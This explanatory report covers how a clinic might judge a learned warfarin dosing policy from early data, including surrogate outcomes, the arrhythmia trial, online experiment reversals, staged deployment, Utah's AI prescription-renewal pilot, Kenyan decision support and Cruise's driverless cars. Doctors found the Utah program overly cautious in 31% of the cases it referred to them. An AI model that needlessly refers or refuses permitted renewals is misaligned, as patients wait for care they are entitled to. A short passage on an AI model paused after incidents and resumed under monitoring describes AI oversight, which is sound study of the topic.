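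The same bias arises when the clinic chooses among methods instead of policies. Nam, Nie and colleagues report four versions of their own estimator at four lengths of the HIV run. On the reading used above, the 16 implied estimates range from about 333 to 354. If the clinic computed all of them and reported the highest, it would again be selecting an estimate that was high partly by chance, so it should choose the method and the length of the run before the first patient starts.

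## When early results point the wrong way

If an early measure improves while the outcome gets worse, relying on it leads to the wrong decision, unlike an error of a point or two in an estimate, which may not change the decision.

### When an early measure can replace a later one

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for using a surrogate in place of an outcome. Once an analyst knows a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the outcome. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, write this as

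A ⊥ Y | S, X

where A is the treatment, Y the outcome, S the surrogate and X the patient's characteristics before treatment. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

Under Prentice's criterion, two patients at the clinic with the same age, kidney function, and INR readings over the first ten weeks must have the same chance of a stroke or major bleed within two years, even if one follows the learned rule and the other the written rule. Soft surrogacy is weaker and concerns only the average outcomes under the two rules.

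Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang use the criterion in their surrogate index, which combines two datasets. One comes from an experiment that records the treatment and the early measures but ends before the outcome. The other contains records of the early measures and the outcome but not the treatment. The analyst uses these records to predict the outcome from the early measures, and this prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares its average in the two treatment groups.

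Suppose the clinic had assigned patients to the two rules at random, and after ten weeks 80% of those under the learned rule had settled, compared with 60% under the written rule. Based on the outcomes in the clinic's past records, the average index is 93.5% for the learned rule and 92% for the written rule, an estimated benefit of 1.5 percentage points.

This estimate is right only if random assignment produced similar groups, Prentice's criterion holds, and the relation between early measures and outcome is the same in the records as in the experiment (the comparability assumption). If the clinic has begun to treat high blood pressure more aggressively since it made the records, patients with the same INR readings will now have fewer strokes than patients in the records did. The clinic's actual check has no randomised comparison group, so the clinic can't assume similar groups either.

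Hidden differences between patients can undermine these assumptions. Patients who take their tablets on time are more likely to settle, and they may also exercise more and have fewer strokes for that reason. Suppose the records show a gap of 7.5 points between settled and unsettled patients, but settling is worth only 3 points to any given patient. A rule that settles another 20% of patients then gains 0.6 points, not 1.5. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it determines which rule a patient follows but not which patients settle.

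Adjusting for recorded differences may not be enough. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements people heard. Researchers compared the experiment's results with estimates from various observational methods, some of which used detailed information about listeners. These estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

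Hung and Chen try to correct for hidden differences by using indirect measures of them. In a job training study, for instance, test scores from before the course can partly reveal ability, and a survey after it, motivation. They tested their method on data from Job Corps, a US training programme, and their estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary surrogate index was biased. But they still have to assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measure.

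### Why a continuing policy strains the assumptions

That assumption is hard to defend for a policy that keeps choosing doses after the measurement, as the learned rule does. Two patients with the same early readings can receive different doses in week 30 because they follow different rules, and one of those doses may cause a bleed.

Hung and Chen call an effect that bypasses the early measure a direct effect. They explain that no analysis of the two datasets can identify it, because the experiment lacks the outcome and the records lack the treatment.

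Online companies face the same difficulty when they permanently change how they rank posts or videos. Sigerson and colleagues write that such a change violates the classical surrogacy assumptions because it continues to affect users after the experiment. They mention methods that instead assume each period depends only on the state in the period before. SLED also relies on this assumption, which is no easier to verify for a two-year horizon.

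A policy can also change the meaning of the surrogate. An expert in their workshop described companies that find a link between activity at 7 days and activity at 60 days. If a team then sends every user a notification on day 7, activity rises that day but no longer shows that users like the product. A learned dosing rule could have a similar effect. Petch and colleagues rewarded their program for each day with the INR in range, so a check based on INR would measure what such a program had been trained to improve. If some ways of steadying the INR do little to prevent strokes, training on this reward would not steer the program away from them.

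### The surrogate paradox

In a surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the outcome, even though patients with better surrogate values generally have better outcomes.

Suppose that 6 of every 100 heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats die each year. A drug suppresses the irregular beats, which alone would cut deaths to 5 per 100. But the drug is also directly toxic to the heart, which adds 3 deaths, so 8 per 100 die. A researcher who measures only heartbeats would predict 5. The researcher is right that suppressing irregular beats helps, but the heartbeat data don't reflect the 3 deaths from toxicity.

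Even a small direct effect can reverse the result, because it only has to exceed the benefit that comes through the surrogate, which here is one death per 100. A treatment with a modest predicted benefit, such as the clinic's 1.5 points, is therefore more vulnerable to this reversal than one with a large benefit.

A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome provides little protection. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, construct a case in which

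S = A + αX + noise and Y = −A + αX + noise

Here A is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else, X is a background trait that half of people have, and α is how strongly the trait affects both measures. Treatment raises everyone's surrogate, S, by 1 and lowers everyone's outcome, Y, by 1. The correlation between S and Y is (α² − 1) / (α² + 5), which is 0.94 when α is 10. The trait affects both measures so strongly that it hides the treatment's opposite effects on them.

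Researchers distinguish between two kinds of surrogate, as Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*. A surrogate is individual-level if patients with better values also have better outcomes, and trial-level if treatments that improve it more also improve the outcome more. Predicting a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate requires trial-level evidence.

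Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, simulated a similar problem for a policy that chooses which message to send to each user of an online marketplace. They boosted the early measure most for the messages with the worst long-term results. Across users, the early measure still correlated with the long-term result at 0.77. But a policy that maximised the early measure chose the worst message, and its long-term result was 50% lower than if it had chosen messages at random. In a second simulation, they gave the best messages the largest boost instead. The correlation was almost the same, at 0.80, but the policy chose the best message.

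The two simulations differed in how the early measure ranked the messages, with exactly the wrong order in the harmful case and the right order in the other. The researchers built the reversal into their simulation, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often. On their company's real system, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, but with only five messages this could easily be due to chance. They recommend stopping if the relation is clearly negative and otherwise running a live test.

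The clinic can't make this comparison with records from only one earlier rule. It would need records of several past rule changes, showing how each affected both INR and strokes. Even then, the average relation wouldn't be enough, because results differ between trials. Hughes and colleagues recommend a prediction interval, which allows for those differences and covers the likely result of a new trial. If past trials gave the average error of a surrogate's predictions with a standard error of 0.5 points, but the error varied between trials with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for a new trial would be √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.1 points.

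### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A real case closely resembles the invented heart drug example. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress these beats, and doctors widely assumed that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption.

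Patients first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They entered the main trial if a drug suppressed their extra heartbeats, and the investigators then randomly assigned them to continue with that drug or take a placebo. In April 1989, the trial's safety monitoring board found more deaths among patients taking encainide or flecainide than among those taking the matching placebos, and the investigators stopped both drugs.

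Echt and colleagues published the detailed results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythms caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats but increased the kind of death they were meant to prevent.

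A check based on extra beats would have passed these drugs, since the trial randomised only patients in whom a drug had already reduced them. A check that counted deaths would have been more likely to reveal the harm. If the deaths were spread evenly over time, there would have been about 15 in the drug group and 6 in the placebo group after ten weeks. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in twenty. The clinic expects only about four strokes and major bleeds in its first ten weeks, so it couldn't rely on getting such an early warning.

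Without the placebo group, doctors could easily have attributed the 63 deaths to heart disease, because everyone in the trial had survived a heart attack. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, call these drugs the most famous case of the surrogate paradox and write that the mistake killed thousands of people before anyone discovered it. That figure refers to deaths in ordinary care, since only 89 people in total died in the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo.

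### How often reversals happen online

Most of the experts at a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues thought that early results rarely reverse, and a famous failure doesn't show otherwise. Netflix's 95% agreement between decisions at two weeks and at two months supports their view. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. At Pinterest, a new badging feature raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so the effect shrank but stayed positive.

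The experts also thought that published work exaggerates the problem, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper than an effect that stays the same. They often found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome, such as using this week's visits as a stand-in for visits in six months.

The Netflix figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If a company launched 10% of its changes, and its decisions at two weeks were unrelated to those at two months, the two would still agree 82% of the time, mostly because it would reject the same changes twice. The results at two months also include the first two weeks, which makes agreement more likely. Microsoft's test would miss an effect that went from clearly good to slightly bad.

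The available experiments aren't a representative sample. Companies usually stop a test early if the results are very bad, so they know less about the long-run effects of changes that looked harmful at first. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

They also give several examples of reversals.

| Change | Early result | Later result | Error if judged early |
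|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content | Activity was higher after one month, with about 0.4% more posts and other items shown | Activity was lower after two years | False pass |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent was higher after a year | False stop |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months | False stop |

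Bing once deliberately gave some users worse search results. They had to refine their searches more often to complete the same task, so a company that measured success by the number of searches might have seen an improvement. Over time, these users lost confidence and came back less often. Similarly, some games push players to spend more, which raises revenue at first but drives players away later.

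In most of these cases, the early measure rose because the change used up something the company needed later, such as users' trust or patience. This suggests checking whether any new policy could improve the early numbers in a way that harms the later outcome. In warfarin dosing, frequent large corrections might bring the INR into range quickly but leave patients so tired of the changes that some stop following the instructions.

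Effects can also change in size without changing direction. Pandora found that some effects of additional advertising were more than twice as large after one year as after two months. This matters to the clinic, which compares the estimated policy value with a minimum of 90%. A one-point harm at ten weeks might be acceptable if it stayed that size, but not if it grew to three points.

### What carries over to medicine

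The platform evidence is a good reason not to assume that early results usually mislead, and medicine also has examples of early results that proved correct. Hsiao and Parast cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that received early approval because it improved blood measurements. Longer studies confirmed that it extended patients' lives.

The clinic can't assume that its early results will be reversed as rarely as the platforms' are. Online, the early measure is often the outcome itself, measured over a shorter period, whereas the clinic uses INR readings to predict strokes and bleeds, which are different events with several other causes. The workshop's experts warned that measuring an outcome over a shorter period works poorly for rare, one-time events such as travel bookings. Strokes are rarer still, so the clinic has to use a different measure and accept the additional assumptions that requires.

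The platforms also have much more experience. Those with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, many of them small changes to an existing product. The experts were less confident about new products and radical changes. A clinic that replaces its dosing rule for the first time has no similar changes to learn from.

Mistakes also have different consequences. Facebook could restore its clickbait filters after two years and probably win back some of the lost activity, but a clinic can't undo a stroke. If the clinic considers a false pass 20 times as bad as a false stop, it can't ignore a 5% risk of reversal, as a streaming service reasonably could. Sample size matters too, because a rare fatal complication can't be detected with 500 patients, even though a small change in activity can be detected by averaging across millions of users.

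The lesson about mechanisms applies to medicine better than the percentages do. Doctors may know how a new rule could cause harm without affecting early INR readings, just as a product team may know that clickbait annoys people. If doctors can name a plausible mechanism, the low rate of reversals at Netflix shouldn't reassure them.

### How large an error would reverse the conclusion

The clinic calculated earlier that its policy passes unless the later weeks bring at least 2.9 points of harm that the early data didn't predict. Statisticians have developed more general versions of this calculation.

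*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) considers an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new study that measured only the surrogate.

1. Use the old study to draw a curve for each treatment group that shows the average outcome at every value of the surrogate.
2. Generate a pair of alternative curves that differ at random from the originals.
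3. Apply the alternative curves to the surrogate values in the new study and calculate the treatment effect.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.

The resilience probability is the share of repetitions in which the treatment is harmful. Despite the name, a high value means a greater risk of a surrogate paradox, and the paper's discussion reverses the meaning at one point. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the calculated effects, such as the 10th. The resilience set contains the amounts of random variation for which this bound is zero or higher.

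Suppose the clinic had run the randomised comparison and estimated a benefit of 1.5 points. If the alternative curves change this effect with a standard deviation of 1 point, the resilience probability is about 7%. If the standard deviation is 3 points, it is 31%. With the 10th percentile as the bound, the conclusion holds if the standard deviation is below about 1.2 points. Doctors can then discuss whether the relation between INR and strokes could plausibly differ by more than that under the new rule.

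The researchers tried the method on two trials that compared three HIV drugs with two. The surrogate was the change in CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood, both after 24 weeks. They used data from 830 patients in one trial to predict the outcome for 352 patients in the other and got a resilience probability of 0.014. But they had set the amount of variation by hand, and with larger values they also considered, the resilience bound was negative. The 0.014 is therefore a hypothetical result, not an estimate of how often such trials mislead.

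The method also assumes that the relation is as likely to change in the treatment's favour as against it. The invented heart drug was predicted to prevent one death per 100 patients. With a standard deviation of one death per 100, the resilience probability would be 16%, but the probability of a shift as large as the drug's actual toxicity would be only about 1 in 700. An analyst with no reason to suspect toxicity would probably have chosen too small a standard deviation.

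An analyst who has several past studies can estimate the variation instead of choosing it. Hsiao and Parast did this with data from a schizophrenia trial, treating the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study. The surrogate was a short symptom questionnaire and the outcome a longer one. They set aside two psychiatrists and used data from the other 26 to make predictions for them. The resilience probability was 0.15 for the psychiatrist whose patients had shown a surrogate paradox and 0.02 for the one whose patients had not. The probability was correctly higher where the paradox had occurred, but the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

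Their simulations also show how much the result depends on the shape of the curves. In one case, the true probability of a paradox was 0.078. A method that allowed flexible curves estimated 0.082 on average, while one that assumed straight lines estimated 0.838.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, preparing for the worst case. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so trial data are compatible with many patterns of individual benefit and harm. The researchers measure how much the surrogate improves predictions of individual treatment effects, and choose the way of using it that performs best under the least favourable of these patterns. If the data are compatible with hidden harm, the measure shrinks towards zero, meaning the surrogate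 offers little reliable help.

The method is cautious enough that it can discount a surrogate that would have predicted well. It also requires a randomised trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The clinic could use it to judge INR as a surrogate in past warfarin trials, but those trials can't show whether the new rule affects the outcome directly.

### Choosing whom to treat

A surrogate can mislead even if it correctly shows that a treatment helps everyone. Xu and colleagues show this for decisions where there is only enough treatment for some people.

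Suppose half of the clinic's patients are frail, and the clinic can offer closer supervision to half of its patients. For frail patients, supervision increases the time spent with their INR in range by 5 percentage points and prevents 4 strokes or major bleeds per 100 patients. For the others, it increases time in range by 10 points but prevents only 2 events per 100, because their risk was already lower. If the clinic chooses the patients whose INR will improve most, it supervises those who aren't frail and prevents 2 events per 100 supervised patients. Choosing at random would prevent 3, and choosing the frail patients would prevent 4.

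Xu and colleagues prove the point with a constructed example like this one, but they didn't observe it in their real data. They analysed more than 25 million records from experiments by the advertising company Criteo, where the outcome was a purchase and the surrogates were whether a person visited the website and whether they saw the advertisement. They estimated what would happen if the company could advertise to only 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of people. Choosing people by either surrogate did better than choosing at random in every test.

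Choosing people by their predicted visits still led to fewer additional purchases than choosing them by predicted purchases would have. In one test with a 5% budget, the totals were about 4.2 and 6.2 per 10,000 people. People have to visit a website before they can buy from it, so it makes sense that the two rankings mostly agree. The clinic has less reason to expect such agreement, since frailty could make a patient's INR harder to control and also make a bleed more likely.

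## Staged deployment in medicine and in driverless cars

An early check can pass a harmful policy. Staged deployment starts with few people following the policy, so that a mistake discovered early affects fewer of them. The organisation uses the policy on a small scale, looks at the results, and only then extends it to more patients or loosens its restrictions.

Zhao recommends following replay on past records and silent deployment with limited decision support and then a controlled study. A policy that does well can then make some decisions alone and finally enter wider use.

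### What each stage can show

A replay needs only old records, so it exposes nobody to the new policy. It gives the clinic the estimates described earlier but doesn't show how doctors react to a recommendation on the screen.

Silent deployment doesn't change anyone's treatment either. The clinic learns whether lab results reach the program in time and whether today's patients resemble those in the records, but it sees the program's decisions only in isolation. Suppose a patient's INR is 1.7, the program recommends raising the dose by 25%, and the doctor raises it by 10%. Four weeks later the INR is 1.9, and the program makes a new recommendation based on that reading. The clinic never learns what the INR would have been after the larger increase, or what the program would have recommended next. A rule that would overcorrect first in one direction and then in the other can therefore look sensible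 at every visit during silent deployment.

The clinic may also find it hard to keep the program's recommendations from the doctor. If the program recommends stopping warfarin and a researcher notices that the patient's INR is dangerously high, the patient could die unless the researcher speaks up. The clinic should decide beforehand who reads the output and when that person must warn the doctor.

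In the approval stage, doctors see each recommendation and accept, change or reject it. Patients now receive some of the program's doses, so the clinic sees the first outcomes of those doses. These outcomes come from what Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy, so the clinic can't use them to tell how the program would perform without the doctors.

Doctors' checks can greatly reduce the number of dangerous recommendations that reach patients. If a share e of the recommendations is dangerous and doctors catch a share c of those, then dangerous recommendations that reach patients make up a share e(1 − c) of the total. Suppose the clinic's 500 patients make 1,500 visits in ten weeks, and the program makes one recommendation per visit. If 2% of the recommendations are dangerous and doctors catch 90% of those, the program makes 30 dangerous recommendations and three reach patients. If the clinic then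 stops the doctors' checks because so few patients came to harm, about 30 dangerous recommendations will reach patients over the next ten weeks at the same rate.

The number of dangerous recommendations that reach patients can also rise while the program stays the same. Doctors who have approved hundreds of sensible doses tend to read the next one less carefully, a habit known as automation bias. If they catch 60% of 30 dangerous recommendations instead of 90%, 12 reach patients instead of three. Zhao advises recording doctors' response times and how they can override the program. The clinic could also measure c, the share that doctors catch, directly by adding a few doses it knows to be wrong and intercepting any that a doctor approves.

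Before removing supervision, the clinic therefore has to judge the recommendations as well as the outcomes. Specialists could review all the overridden doses and a sample of the accepted ones, without knowing which the program had suggested. Some overrides will turn out to be the doctor's mistake. But the clinic still won't know what a rejected dose would have done, and comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with patients whose doctors didn't would bring back confounding.

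Limited independent action is the first stage in which patients receive the policy's doses without a doctor correcting them first. The clinic might let the program set doses alone if the change is 10% or less and the patient's kidneys work well, and have doctors review those doses afterwards. The clinic then sees the outcomes of uncorrected doses, but only within these limits. Doctors would still review the large increases that distinguish the learned rule from the written one before patients received them, so that part of the policy would remain untested.

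In wider use, every eligible patient follows the policy. The clinic now has enough patients to detect some of the rarer harms, but no patients on the old rule to compare them with. If strokes rise by a tenth in the following year, the cause could be the new rule, an older group of patients or a change in how hospitals record strokes. An organisation with several sites can avoid this problem by introducing the policy at one site after another in random order, called a stepped-wedge design. Until the last site switches, some patients remain on the old rule for comparison.

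### Risks that staging creates

Doctors usually choose the first patients with care, which protects those patients but can make the results misleading. Suppose that over two years the learned rule prevents one stroke or major bleed per 100 robust patients and causes five per 100 frail ones. If 10% of the first patients are frail, the rule prevents a net 0.4 events per 100 patients. If 40% of all the clinic's patients are frail, wider use causes a net 1.4 events per 100, even though the rule and its effect on each kind of patient haven't changed.

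The clinic could reweight the early results to match its whole population if it has recorded which patients are frail. But a first group of 500 would include only 50 frail patients, and the expected harm among them would be two or three extra events in two years. It is safer to enrol frail patients deliberately, in small numbers and with closer supervision, before applying the rule to everyone.

Harm can also appear after the stage has ended. Suppose the first 500 patients pass at ten weeks, the clinic enrols another 4,500, and the rule begins to cause bleeding in the eighth month of use. When the first group starts to bleed, the second group has already followed the rule for about 25 weeks. A check ten weeks into the second stage wouldn't have helped, because it would have covered the same early period as the first check. The clinic therefore has to keep following each group for the full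 two years and let late results from the first group stop a later stage. It should also keep each expansion small enough that it could tolerate discovering harm late.

Stopping a policy can cause harm too. A patient might be halfway through a large correction when the clinic returns to the written rule, and staff who don't know about the earlier increase might add another. Withdrawing a drug is more dangerous. Patients who stop the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban early have a higher risk of clots and strokes, so both drugs carry the FDA's most prominent type of warning. A gate therefore needs a plan for the patients already on the policy: who takes over their care, at what dose, and how soon someone tests their blood.

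A stopped deployment can resume later. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused limited internal use of an AI model designed to work on long tasks, after incidents during that use, and had later resumed it with monitoring. A pause at this early stage affects far fewer people than a recall after release. But once a developer has added monitoring, it is testing the model and the monitoring together. As with the clinic's doctors, a period without incidents could then mean that the model behaves better or that the monitoring catches more, and the developer has to look at what the monitoring caught to tell which.

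The first patients bear most of the uncertainty, while later patients get most of the benefit. This is easier to justify if the first patients understand that the rule is new, that nobody has seen its two-year results, and that they can return to the old rule without losing their place at the clinic. The clinic should also ask for consent again when the supervision changes, because a patient who agreed to the program while a doctor approved every dose hasn't agreed to follow it alone. If the clinic begins with the patients who have the fewest alternatives, such as those who live far from a doctor, their agreement may mostly reflect the lack of a choice.

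### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, an AI program from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests from people in Utah. Utah officials waived legal requirements that would have prevented this, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. The program checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and lab tests. The program can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

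*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the three phases. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | New measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription | Share of requests approved, agreement with doctors, technical success |
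| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken to renew |

Doctronic entered phase 1 with evidence from diagnosing and treating new complaints, a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe. Its application cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the program's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. The deployment plan includes no silent stage for renewals, but phase 1 protects patients in a similar way if the doctors review carefully.

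Sources differ on whether the first batch is counted in prescriptions or patients. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and the program then works alone in that class. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients, as does *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*.

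The distinction matters because the agreement covers 192 drugs. If each of the 250 patients renews one prescription, doctors will review an average of 1.3 renewals per drug, and probably none for many of them. The list excludes warfarin but includes apixaban, rivaroxaban and flecainide, one of the drugs that increased deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Doctors still prescribe flecainide to some people with irregular heartbeats but generally avoid it after a heart attack, so a safe renewal depends on the program identifying any heart attack since the last prescription. Phase 1 could end before any doctor has reviewed such a case.

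#### Moving on without a pass mark

The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure but sets no passing threshold. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) describes the condition for starting phase 2 only as "consistent safety." Officials require monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot at any time. But without a threshold set in advance, nobody can calculate how likely an unsafe program is to advance to phase 2.

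Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the program's first results, which cover five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor then looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If the state had set a pass mark of 95%, the program would have failed on the first doctor's judgement alone but passed on the combined one.

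The 97% can't be lower than the 91%, because a second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the program. To treat both kinds of error alike, the reviewers would also have needed to send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor, who might have objected to a few.

If these rates hold in phase 2 and each of the 1,000 patients makes one request, the program will issue about 720 renewals before a doctor sees them. In about 65 of these, a reviewing doctor would have asked for more information first, and in about 22, neither of two doctors would have approved the renewal as it stood. Most of these problem cases may be harmless. Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to rate earlier disagreements and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". But the doctors will now find the problem cases after the pharmacy has received the prescription.

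Phase 3 would reveal fewer of them. If the program issues 1,000 renewals in a month, including 30 that neither doctor would approve, and doctors review a random 5%, there is about a one in five chance that the sample contains none of the 30.

#### What the agreement rate leaves out

The reviewing doctors worked from the information the program had gathered. If the program failed to ask about a recent fall, or the patient forgot to mention one, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement. The patient's own clinic might have the fall on file. In May the state considered whether to make access to that file a condition of the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

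The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. They may be conscientious, but their employer benefits from a high agreement rate. The state has since started an independent review.

Phase 1 does not measure health outcomes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that, about three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. That is reassuring about sudden, obvious failures, but less so about slow harm. If a patient's kidneys slowly worsen on a drug that a doctor would have stopped, the patient may see another doctor months later and never connect the damage to the drug. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

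In the same update, it said that outside testers who tried to misuse the program had found potential weaknesses. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

#### A program that changes between phases

Doctors found the program overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Adam Oskowitz, co-chief executive of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but it would also create a new policy, and the 91% figure describes only the cautious one. The added approvals would be borderline cases, where mistakes are most likely, so doctors should review them from the start, as in phase 1.

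Utah officials wrote that they "aren't rushing" to become less cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the same article, health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns of scope creep, in which the maker of an AI system that people have already accepted may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to the list, including some injectable ones.

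The phases may be changing. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase 2, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The report could be mistaken, or the state may have approved a change, which the agreement allows with written approval from the office's director. Either way, patients and doctors have reason to want the current version made public before phase 2 begins.

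#### The dispute and the current status

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This is a fair defence of phase 1, but much of the criticism concerned the later phases. The American College of Physicians objected to renewals that no doctor reviews at the time, and pointed out that a refill request can be when someone notices that a patient is getting worse. A doctor reviewing the renewal days later could still notice this, but checking only a 5% sample would miss most such cases.

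Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase 1. In October, a doctor had to approve every recommendation before it reached the pharmacy, as Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The slow pace is to the state's credit, since nobody has yet removed the doctors on the basis of five months of agreement rates. But it also uses up the agreement's term, which is 12 months from signing in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. About ten weeks of the first year had passed before launch.

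On 5 October, Utah announced three more pilots (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). One, from August AI, renews existing prescriptions, as Doctronic's program does. Another, from Nolla Health, can issue new prescriptions for certain acne treatments, which Doctronic's program is not allowed to do. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that all three begin with review by licensed professionals and that the state has brought in outside evaluators. Evaluators with no stake in the result address one of the main weaknesses of the Doctronic data. But the state started a second renewal program before there was evidence of how the first performs without a doctor's approval.

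### Decision support in Nairobi clinics

Utah's published results include no comparison group, but a larger study in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), did have one. It examined 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had access to AI Consult, a program that reads the notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal warns of a possibly serious mistake. The clinician has to look at it but makes the final decision.

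Penda introduced the program in steps. Clinicians first had time to get used to it, and then managers began to coach them and track how they responded to its warnings. The program ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see how often it would have warned them. The silent stage and the decision-support stage therefore ran at the same time in the same clinics, so a change in seasonal illnesses would have affected both groups.

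Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. By the end, about 20% of visits in this group finished with an unresolved red warning, compared with about 40% in the other. The researchers attribute part of the success to the coaching. If Penda had judged the program by its first few weeks, it might have concluded that clinicians ignored it.

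The evidence on patients' health is weaker. About 4% of patients in each group reported afterwards that they weren't feeling better, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The reviewers also had to judge errors from the clinicians' notes, and a program that prompts fuller notes can reduce apparent errors more than it changes the care. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model the program used.

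Like phase 1 in Utah, the study measured how clinicians and the program performed together. Its results support giving clinicians the warnings, but they can't show what would happen if the program chose treatments itself.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. The stages resemble those in medicine, except that driverless cars also put people outside the car at risk, and a pedestrian cannot opt out the way a patient can refuse a new dosing rule.

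Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through every step. It received a permit for driverless tests in October 2020 and one for deployment in September 2021. In June 2022, the commission let it charge for rides without a driver, but only at night, in part of San Francisco and at up to 30 miles per hour. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

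Cruise reported that in their first million miles without a driver, its cars had about half as many collisions as human drivers in comparable conditions, and far fewer in which they were mainly at fault. The company compiled these figures itself. A million miles is enough to learn something about minor collisions, but not about deaths, which occur about once every 80 million miles on American roads.

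On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

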